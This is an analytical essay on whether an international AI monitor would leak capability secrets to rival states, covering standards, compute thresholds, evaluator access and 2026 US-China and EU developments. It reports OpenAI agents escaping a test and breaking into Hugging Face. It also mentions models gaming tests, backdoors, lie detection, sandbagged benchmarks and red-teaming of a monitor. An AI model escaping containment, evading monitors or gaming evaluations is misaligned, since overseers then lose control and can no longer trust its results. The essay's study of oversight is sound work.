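# Proliferation risks when an international body monitors AI firms

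## The worry and the argument behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them. Only a few such firms exist, most of them in the United States and China, and they keep much of their work secret. Since at least 2023, researchers, officials and some of the firms themselves have discussed an international monitor, a body answerable to several states that would check whether AI firms, or the states that regulate them, follow agreed safety rules. The monitor would have to collect information about the firms, and some of that information might reach a rival state and help engineers there build a stronger system than they could have built alone. Writers on the subject call this a proliferation risk, a term from arms control. Here it means the risk that dangerous or strategically valuable AI capability will spread to states or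 groups that did not have it.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) discussed the problem in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, where they designed an international body. (By civilian AI they mean everything except what states build directly for military, intelligence or similar purposes.) They called the concern "significant" but warned against overstating it.

American officials have reason to worry about what Chinese engineers might learn from inspecting OpenAI or Google, and Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about Americans inspecting a data centre in Guizhou.

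### The making of a frontier model

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names algorithms, data and computing power as the ingredients of recent AI progress. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. Engineers gather text, code and images, clean them, and cut them into short pieces called tokens. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Engineers repeat this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. In a second phase, usually called post-training, engineers train the model on example conversations and on tasks such as repairing software, and the training program reinforces whatever led to good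 results.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, no matter who paid to train it.

This computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb puts the training total at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Training such a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Trager and colleagues use 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

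However, the same number of FLOP can produce different levels of ability, because better methods get more out of each operation. This is called algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Knowledge of methods can therefore partly substitute for chips, which gives a firm a reason to guard its methods even from people who could never get access to its hardware.

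Most users of a frontier model never have access to its weights. They send questions to the firm's computers and get answers. Some firms publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the leading American laboratories have generally kept the weights of their strongest models private. Firms may also restrict the access they sell, as Ho and colleagues mention, because a competitor can use a model's answers to imitate it.

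The weights, the training code and the firm's know-how sit behind that interface. Trager and colleagues give algorithms, data engineering techniques and key hyperparameters as examples of the technical secrets that a monitor's staff might pick up. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose rather than ones the model learns, such as how much to adjust the weights at each training step. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes, which nobody could memorise, but an inspector might remember a good hyperparameter or a trick for filtering data, or write it on an index card.

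### What an international monitor could be

Bodies that people call "monitors" would learn very different amounts about a firm. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, arrange the possibilities by how intrusive they are.

In the lightest form of monitoring, states or firms report on themselves, as governments already do for their emissions under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The AI equivalent might be a register of large training runs. Because the monitor sees only what the reporting party chooses to send, it learns few secrets and probably catches few false reports.

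Further along, the monitor examines governments. Two existing bodies work roughly like this:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well states oversee their own aviation industries.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' measures against money laundering and terrorist financing and puts the weak ones on a public "black" or "grey" list.

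The International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force assess how states regulate their firms, so neither needs an engine maker's designs or a bank's trading strategy. Trager and colleagues build on this model with a body that would certify states, while each state would inspect its own firms.

The more intrusive forms of monitoring put inspectors on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends people to nuclear facilities to check what states have declared, and it refers violations to the UN Security Council. According to Ho and colleagues, some observers have asked whether advanced AI might need a partly similar arrangement, in which an international body detects and inspects large data centres. Inspectors could conceivably go further, reading a firm's training records and running their own evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends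 to do. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

AI monitoring is often compared to nuclear inspection, but the two differ in who would be inspected, which matters for protecting secrets. Trager and colleagues point out that under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The states that already had the bomb shared an interest in keeping it from everyone else. An AI monitor would have to look most closely at the most advanced firms, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. Trager and colleagues add that the five permanent members of the Security Council have largely the same interests on atomic power and aviation, but somewhat divergent interests on AI regulation. Some countries, they write, might see the monitor as a chance to learn what a rival state's best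 firms can do.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

OpenAI has about as much to lose from a leak as any firm in the world, and it has nonetheless come out for an international body. On 13 May 2026, as President Trump arrived in China for talks with President Xi, the company's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that OpenAI would support a US-led organisation with China as a member. He said that it could resemble the IAEA, according to Fox Business, in *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*

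It is unclear how much inspection Lehane had in mind. He specifically suggested linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and works on standards, with the AI safety institutes that other countries have been setting up. Such a network would be very different from nuclear-style inspection. In a blog post on 21 September, OpenAI again asked the US government to work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI, including standards for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reported the post under a headline that included the question of whether China would be okay with that.

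The two governments have meanwhile started to talk. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to the White House, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions inspection.

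On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan is modest, but rivals would still be sharing technical knowledge, so each side will have to decide what to hold back.

The same difficulty affects even the hotline. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to agree on notices of serious incidents, but not on comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, thought both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large firms to report incidents. He also thought the channel would last only if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that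 the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

November brought more rivalry and some further cooperation. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Three days later Trump addressed the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said, according to Anews's *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* also has "globalist", but Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which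 relies on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead. The difference matters here because "globalist" would refer to international bodies in particular, while "robust" would cover strict rules of any kind, including domestic ones. A powerful inspectorate seems unwelcome under either wording.

At the meeting, Xi asked for coordination between the two countries on AI security risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The most definite result, which Bessent described in an interview on 20 November, was an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The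 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

By late November 2026 the two countries had announced a dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding about military decisions. The kind of monitor that OpenAI's comparison with the IAEA suggests would require far more of both countries.

### The argument in five premises

The argument against joining a monitoring body starts with a claim about what inspectors need to know and ends with a recommendation about what a state should do. It has five premises.

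1. **The monitor must learn secrets.** To check the safety rules properly, its staff need capability-relevant information, meaning information that would help its holder build, copy or use a stronger AI system.
2. **Some of these secrets would help a rival that would not soon have them anyway.** The rival could not find them in published papers, work them out alone or steal them from the firm in the time that matters.
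3. **Some of these useful secrets will reach the rival.** A member of staff might pass them on, for instance, or an intruder might copy the monitor's files.
4. **The rival's gain outweighs what monitoring brings the leading state.** Monitoring brings something, such as evidence that the rival is keeping to the rules too, but not enough to pay for the leak.
5. **No design avoids this.** Every monitor that is strong enough to be worth having runs into premises 1 to 4.

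The conclusion is that a leading state should refuse to take part.

Trager and colleagues give the example of an American laboratory that finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient in its use of computation. A monitor would want to know about the method so that it could set sensible rules for large training runs. If the method then leaked to a Chinese laboratory that was short of chips, that laboratory could use its existing hardware for training that used to take ten times as much. An inspection regime that the US government had helped to set up would have undone part of the benefit of its years of restricting chip sales.

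The third premise includes the word "useful" because the argument works only if the leaked secrets include some that satisfy premise 2. Even if some secrets are valuable and some secrets leak, the monitor might leak only trivia.

Premise 4 makes a comparison from the leading state's point of view alone. A monitor could be good for the world as a whole and still leave the country whose firms are ahead worse off. Arms control researchers call a general version of this problem the transparency-security trade-off. The access one side needs to verify an agreement can weaken the other side by exposing its secrets.

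The fifth premise is easy to overlook, but the conclusion is weaker without it. If another design could do the checking without leaking useful secrets, premises 1 to 4 would only give a state grounds to reject the proposed monitor and ask for a better one.

The same argument applies equally well with the countries swapped. Bessent said on 20 November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, which suggests the United States isn't sure. International inspectors inside Chinese data centres could learn which chips were there and how well they worked, and the Chinese government may well prefer that the United States not find out.

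These five premises are a reconstruction, and the politicians and advisers who come closest to making the argument hold only parts of it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, thought in May that talks with China on common interests were worth exploring. But "we have to still protect from against each other", he told Fox Business, and he expected the results to be "a little bit limited" for that reason. His remark resembles premise 4, that rivalry limits cooperation, though he was speaking about talks in general and did not mention inspectors or leaks.

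Trump's position is harder to place. At APEC he objected that regulation would "control or stifle" the technology. This argument reaches a similar conclusion to the worry about proliferation but is separate from it, since someone could hold it while believing that an international body would never leak anything. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. VOA also reports that he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. Both positions are much closer to the worry about proliferation, because a leak through a monitor would share that lead unintentionally.

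In discussing arms-control treaties and other high-stakes agreements about states' AI development, Ho and colleagues write that governments may worry that "international inspections could compromise state secrets to the benefit of adversaries". They add that information-security protocols could partly address this worry.

Trager and colleagues, who support international governance, go further. They write that if an international body scrutinised the most advanced firms, "proliferation through the monitoring process would be likely", because its staff would probably need so much access to development techniques to make sure that systems were safe. For such a body, they accept premise 1 and come close to accepting premise 3, but they disagree with premise 5. Their own design leaves the inspection of firms to national regulators. They think this would remove much of the danger but not all of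 it, because the people who write the international standards may themselves need to know what the best laboratories know.

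## What each kind of AI standard requires a monitor to know

The first premise is that a monitor must learn secrets to check safety rules properly. How far that is true depends on the rule and on which of three jobs the monitor's staff are doing: writing the standard, judging whether a firm that meets it is safer, or checking that a given firm meets it.

Writing a speed limit, enforcing it and judging whether it is the right limit require very different knowledge. Anyone can write "50 kilometres an hour" on a sign, and a police officer can check a car's speed with a radar gun without knowing anything about engines. Deciding whether 50 is the right number takes accident statistics. For AI, Trager and colleagues expect the need for frontier knowledge to arise "particularly when it comes to evaluating the standards themselves".

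The table lists eight kinds of standard, roughly in order of how much secret knowledge a monitor would need.

| Kind of standard | To write it | To judge whether it is any good | To check a firm | Firm's secrets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tests | A definition of unfair treatment | Knowledge of how people use the model | Answers to many queries | Almost none |
| Tests for dangerous outputs | A list of help the model must not give | Expertise in weapons, hacking or fraud | Answers from the version that the public will get | Few |
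| Tests with strong elicitation | A level of effort that testers must reach | The best current ways to get more out of a model | A version without refusals, its written reasoning, the right to retrain it, perhaps its internals | Some |
| Compute thresholds | A number | The current level of algorithmic efficiency | Chips used and running time | Two figures per model |
| Security for weights | Ordinary security practice, adapted | Knowledge of what attackers can do | The firm's defences and staff access rules | Many, mostly about defences |
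| Rules on training methods | Knowledge of the methods in use | Knowledge of what those methods do to a model | Code, data, intermediate versions and training records | Most |
| Review of the full safety argument | A list of claims that the firm must support | Experience of how such arguments fail | Whatever evidence the firm relies on | Possibly anything |
| Incident reports | A definition of an incident | Data on incidents, including those outside the definition | A notice; for an investigation, transcripts, staff and training records | Few for a notice, many for an investigation |

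A monitor doesn't need sensitive information to check bias tests, and largely doesn't need it to check tests for dangerous outputs. It does need such information to enforce rules on training methods, and to conduct a full safety review whenever the firm's argument rests on how it trained the model. A monitor that stuck to the easier kinds of standard could do useful work without learning much, but it might miss the dangers people most want a monitor to catch.

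### Tests on a model's answers

Trager and colleagues think that standards against algorithmic bias mostly raise no proliferation problem. An experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) supports this view. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers, each with its own gap between the average predictions for two groups of people. They then trained an auditor program to estimate the gap, varying its access to the classifier's internals, the number of queries it could use (from 4 to 100), and its size.

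The gap can range from 0 to 1. Extra queries cut the average error in estimating it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor was reasonably large. A larger auditor cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone. These classifiers had five inputs each and ran on synthetic data, so they were very different from a frontier model, but the same reasoning should apply to any test that compares outputs.

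A firm could cheat, of course. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input, chosen to flip the result and still look plausible. They scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the yes or no scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06 and the one closest to the input 0.05. (Hidden layers are the intermediate stages of the computation between input and answer.)

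A monitor can test a model for bias without knowing any of the firm's secrets, unless it is unsure that it is talking to the real model, in which case it needs to know some. For a model already on sale, the monitor can instead buy access under an ordinary customer's name, which makes it harder for the firm to single out the test queries, but this option isn't available before the model's release.

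Standards for dangerous outputs may also take little proprietary knowledge to write. Trager and colleagues give the example of a standard that tests whether a model will explain how to carry out acts of terrorism. They point to tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

In August 2025, two direct competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, tested the safety of each other's models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported. Each firm relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions. The tests covered only models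 already on the market, and GPT-5 was not yet available.

Whoever writes such a test may need a different kind of sensitive information. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, an expert has to write down what real help would look like. Trager and colleagues say that setting standards could spread knowledge of specific ways to cause harm with AI. This knowledge is dangerous, but it isn't a firm's secret and wouldn't help anyone train a better model.

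The test questions may also have to stay hidden from the firm, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote of a recent pilot that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The checker does need the finished product. In the spring of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Outsiders therefore had only OpenAI's word. Knowing how OpenAI had trained the model would not have shown them whether the safeguards now worked.

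### Tests that need strong elicitation

A model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, because it refused, or because the tester prompted it badly. A test for a standard such as "cannot do this even with expert help" is therefore only as reliable as its elicitation, the techniques testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

A standard can easily require testers to try hard to draw out a model's capabilities, but judging whether they tried hard enough is difficult because firms often know best how to get more from their own models. For instance, firms build the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Trager and colleagues include knowledge of how to add capabilities to a released model among the things that could leak through standard-setting.

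*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside testers, each of which includes the access below it. The paper matches these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which firms can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

- **Access Level 1:** Testers send queries and read answers, which researchers call black-box access. They also get a version of the model without refusal training, its written reasoning, and the ability to switch off safety filters. The firm tells them which topics it excluded from the training data and describes its safeguards.
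- **Access Level 2:** Testers can also retrain the model on their own data, change how it picks words, and see the probability it gives to each possible token. This is grey-box access. The firm describes its own testing methods in detail.
- **Access Level 3:** Testers see activations and gradients, the intermediate values inside the network and the signals used to adjust its weights. This is white-box access. They also get a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the design of the scaffolding.

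More information can leak at each level of access. At Level 2, a tester could use the token probabilities to work out architectural details such as the network's width. With activations and gradients, a tester might recover some of the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues note that the firm can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through an interface, and they think Level 2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. But they have in mind evaluators whom the firm accepts and binds by contract, and the risk would be harder to manage with an international body whose staff came partly from rival states.

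Goyal and colleagues' third experiment bears on whether Level 3 is worthwhile. The auditor had to detect when a language model was lying, meaning that it had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The experiment used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, seeing the hidden layer closest to the output raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average. Each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less.

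An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers scored 0.90. An auditor with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. If that held in general, a monitor could ask for one layer's activations without needing access to the rest of the model.

The result may not hold in general. One of the four models, Mistral's, kept yielding useful signals at deeper layers. More worryingly, when Goyal and colleagues tested the auditor on kinds of lie it had not trained on, its average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, it did little better than guessing, and more access made it slightly worse. The auditor had apparently learned the signs of one kind of lie, so the result is better evidence of the weakness of current lie detectors than of how much access a good one would need.

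Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for shallow access with more data or computing power. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that one kind of access can replace another, noting that testers may find it very hard to discover a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) from outside, even with all the training data. Both can be right, because more data will reveal the traces that lies about simple facts leave in ordinary answers, but a backdoor leaves no traces until someone happens to use the trigger.

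Some of what a monitor would want to know when judging these standards is unknown even to the firms, so access to all their secrets would not reveal it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford, one of Trager's co-authors, said of evaluating systems made up of several agents, "It's a mess." *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports little consensus on protocols for outside evaluations.

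### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer unless the developer can show otherwise. The threshold is a single number, but keeping it right requires more information, because developers can train equally capable models with less compute as algorithms improve.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start takes 10²⁵ / gᵗ FLOP after t years. If g is 3, then after two years it takes 10²⁵ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold still set at 10²⁵ would by then exempt models as capable as those it originally covered.

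The right threshold is sensitive to g. After two years, it is 2.5 × 10²⁴ if efficiency only doubles each year and about 6 × 10²³ if it quadruples. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to know the level of efficiency fairly well.

This assumes the rule is meant to catch models that reach a fixed level of ability. If it is meant to catch only the few strongest models at any time, the threshold has to follow the size of the largest training runs, and efficiency matters much less.

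Trager and colleagues point out in a footnote that a regulator can know how efficient a firm's algorithms are without knowing the algorithms themselves. The regulator can estimate efficiency from how much computation the firm used and how well the model did on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Similarly, you can work out a car's fuel economy from the petrol it used and the distance it drove, without opening the bonnet.

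Suppose a firm trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and it scores 60% on a benchmark. Two years later, another model gets the same score with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Efficiency has risen fivefold, or by a factor of about 2.2 each year.

The scores will usually differ, and the regulator has to allow for that. Suppose the newer model used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 65%, and the older methods gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in computation. To score five points higher, the older methods would have needed about 3.2 times as much computation, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 6.3 times what the newer model used, so the newer methods are about 6.3 times as efficient.

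The estimate is rough even when both figures are correct. A firm may have trained on questions much like those in the benchmark. It may also have used distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers, in which case some of the computation happened elsewhere. Scores also depend on how much computation the model uses while answering. To correct for these factors, the regulator would have to ask some questions about methods, though asking whether a firm used distillation, for example, is far from asking for its full training method.

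If a firm hides both its model's benchmark score and its training computation, the monitor can still find the score by running the benchmark itself, provided the model is on sale. The training computation is harder to determine from outside. A common estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the length of the training run. For 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days, this gives about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

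An outsider may know which chips a firm used but not how efficiently or for how long it ran them. If the firm could have achieved anywhere from 25% to 50% of peak performance, over 45 to 120 days, the highest estimate of training compute is more than five times the lowest. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a fivefold error equals about a year and a half of progress. For a model that the firm keeps for internal use, the monitor may also lack a benchmark score, in which case the method fails completely.

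Trager and colleagues' point holds only if someone can make firms report the two figures. Even then, firms would have reasons to misreport them. A firm that understates its computation may slip under the threshold, but it also looks more efficient than it is, which gives the regulator a reason to lower the threshold. If the firm also makes its model underperform on the benchmark, the two errors can cancel out, so the regulator doesn't notice either.

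The figures therefore need checking, which requires evidence about hardware. In the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch, firms would tell their national regulator in advance what hardware they planned to use. The regulator would have the technical means to check that the training ran on that hardware, and large data centres would account for all the specialised chips they bought. An inspector making these checks would learn about a firm's chips and schedule, which could interest a rival government but would not teach its engineers how to train a model.

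In the example of the American laboratory that makes training ten times as efficient, a monitor has to know the size of the gain to set a sensible threshold, but not the method behind it. Knowing that a tenfold gain is possible could help a rival, but much less than knowing the method would. Trager and colleagues add that it might be enough for the laboratory's national regulator to know about the advance until the idea starts to spread abroad.

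### Security, training methods and the safety argument

To check that a firm protects its weights, an inspector needs to see the firm's defences, including who has access and what happens when someone tries to break in, but not the weights themselves. Charnock and colleagues put a firm's internal access rules in their deepest level of disclosure and warn that even high-level knowledge of its security design carries risks. Such knowledge could help someone steal the weights, though it wouldn't show a rival how to train a model.

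A good inspection also tends to produce a list of weaknesses. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses internally to spot misbehaving AI agents, and METR announced on 22 October 2026 that they had found several new vulnerabilities. That system monitors agents and does not protect model weights, but an inspector of weight security would have the same sort of list.

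The first premise is strongest for rules on training methods. Suppose a rule forbids firms from training a model in ways that reward it for working around its overseers. Its writers have to know which methods firms use, or they may ban something that no firm does.

A monitor needs even more detail to check a claim about how a model was trained. In November 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models. One is that "Training did not incentivize subversion." *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on thezvi that quotes both organisations, gives the terms. For the first stage, Apollo gets unreleased models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), relevant training data and records of changes that staff made during training. It's hard to see how anyone could check the claim with much less. Answers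 from the finished model might show that it misbehaves, but they could not establish what the training rewarded.

A monitor can sometimes avoid needing a firm's code and data by changing the standard. It can require that the finished model not try to get around its overseers, instead of banning a training method, and then test the model by trying to elicit that behaviour. However, a model might behave well only when it recognises a test, which is one reason a monitor would want to look at the training.

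In a full safety argument, a firm explains why it believes its model won't cause a disaster and gives its evidence. Anthropic wrote one in 2025 about the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and METR reviewed it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft review by one of its own teams, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key staff.

How many secrets a reviewer needs depends on what the firm argues. The evidence is mostly test results if the firm argues that its model isn't capable enough to do serious damage, but much of it will concern training if the firm argues that the model is capable but trustworthy. As models get stronger, the first argument will become harder to make, so reviewers will probably need more secrets than METR did in 2025.

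METR has since reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. After a separate pilot with several firms, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asked for clearer standards on what firms should disclose to an assessor and to the public.

### Incident reports

An incident notice can be short, covering what happened, when, and who might be affected. An incident channel between the United States and China could work with little more than that. Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues say the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

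In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law did not require a report.

Finding out why it happened took more access. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's own proposal for investigating incidents, which goes further and includes transcripts, interviews with employees, and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. An investigator who traces the cause back to training needs the same information as one who checks a training rule.

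### What the EU already collects

The European Commission's AI Office answers to a union of 27 states and supervises firms that are mostly American or Chinese. It is probably the closest existing body to an international monitor of frontier AI, so what it can ask firms for is a useful test of the first premise.

Firms that follow the Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice keep up-to-date documents about each model and give the AI Office the relevant parts when it asks, generally within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. The documentation the Act lists includes a model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and main design choices, and the computation used. A general description may be enough for some of these. But in principle the AI Office can already ask every such firm for the computation used, which is one of the two figures in Trager and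 colleagues' estimate of efficiency, and it could get the other figure by running a benchmark.

The right to ask is fairly new. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on firms' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. When a journalist asked how the Commission would keep such access secure, its spokesman gave no specifics.

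The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and the Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday.

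Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one covering safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, and the other sent to more than 30 firms that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The firms the Commission wrote to included Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The Commission did not publish the names. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later linked the requests to security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says those two firms received requests after their models broke into outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the firms volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers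 these incidents.

It is a little unclear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls requests for information "legally binding", but Mätzler notes that these were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, firms need not answer a simple request for some AI systems, but they risk a fine if their answer is misleading. Requests about general-purpose models are made under a separate provision, Article 91, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

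Article 78 also requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to request only data that they strictly need and to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. How well these legal duties protect the information depends on the people and computers that handle it.

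The AI Office shows that a multinational body can gain the right to request sensitive information from foreign firms. It is weaker evidence that such a body can judge safety from that information, because its first requests were mainly for written accounts of what firms do, which a dishonest firm would willingly supply.

### What outside evaluators get to see

Private evaluators have had deeper access than the AI Office's first requests called for, but seldom for long. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In another case, METR could not see OpenAI's internal test results and instead accepted a statement from the firm that the results didn't contradict METR's findings.

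In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited". OpenAI and Anthropic had made exceptions for the British and American government institutes, giving them several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked.

This changed quickly after the summer's break-ins. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the firm with employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The firms then spent weeks negotiating with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that the firms feared evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. A person familiar with earlier disputes told Reuters that what an evaluator needs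 to judge risk can overlap with what firms regard as crucial intellectual property. These disputes show the first premise in practice, between firms and evaluators the firms chose themselves.

On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

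Anthropic excluded the architecture from METR's review, so it evidently thinks that METR can assess its risks without knowing how the model is put together. If so, a monitor could do a thorough review without learning one of the secrets that a rival would most like to have. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic decided what to exclude, and nobody has yet shown that METR would reach the same conclusions if it knew the architecture.

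Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible for them. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. As recently as January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. The commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

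These arrangements are voluntary, and firms decide whom to admit. But from January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research.

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo has said each will list the questions it couldn't assess. If those lists are short, it will be worth seeing how much of OpenAI's source code and training data the team had to read.

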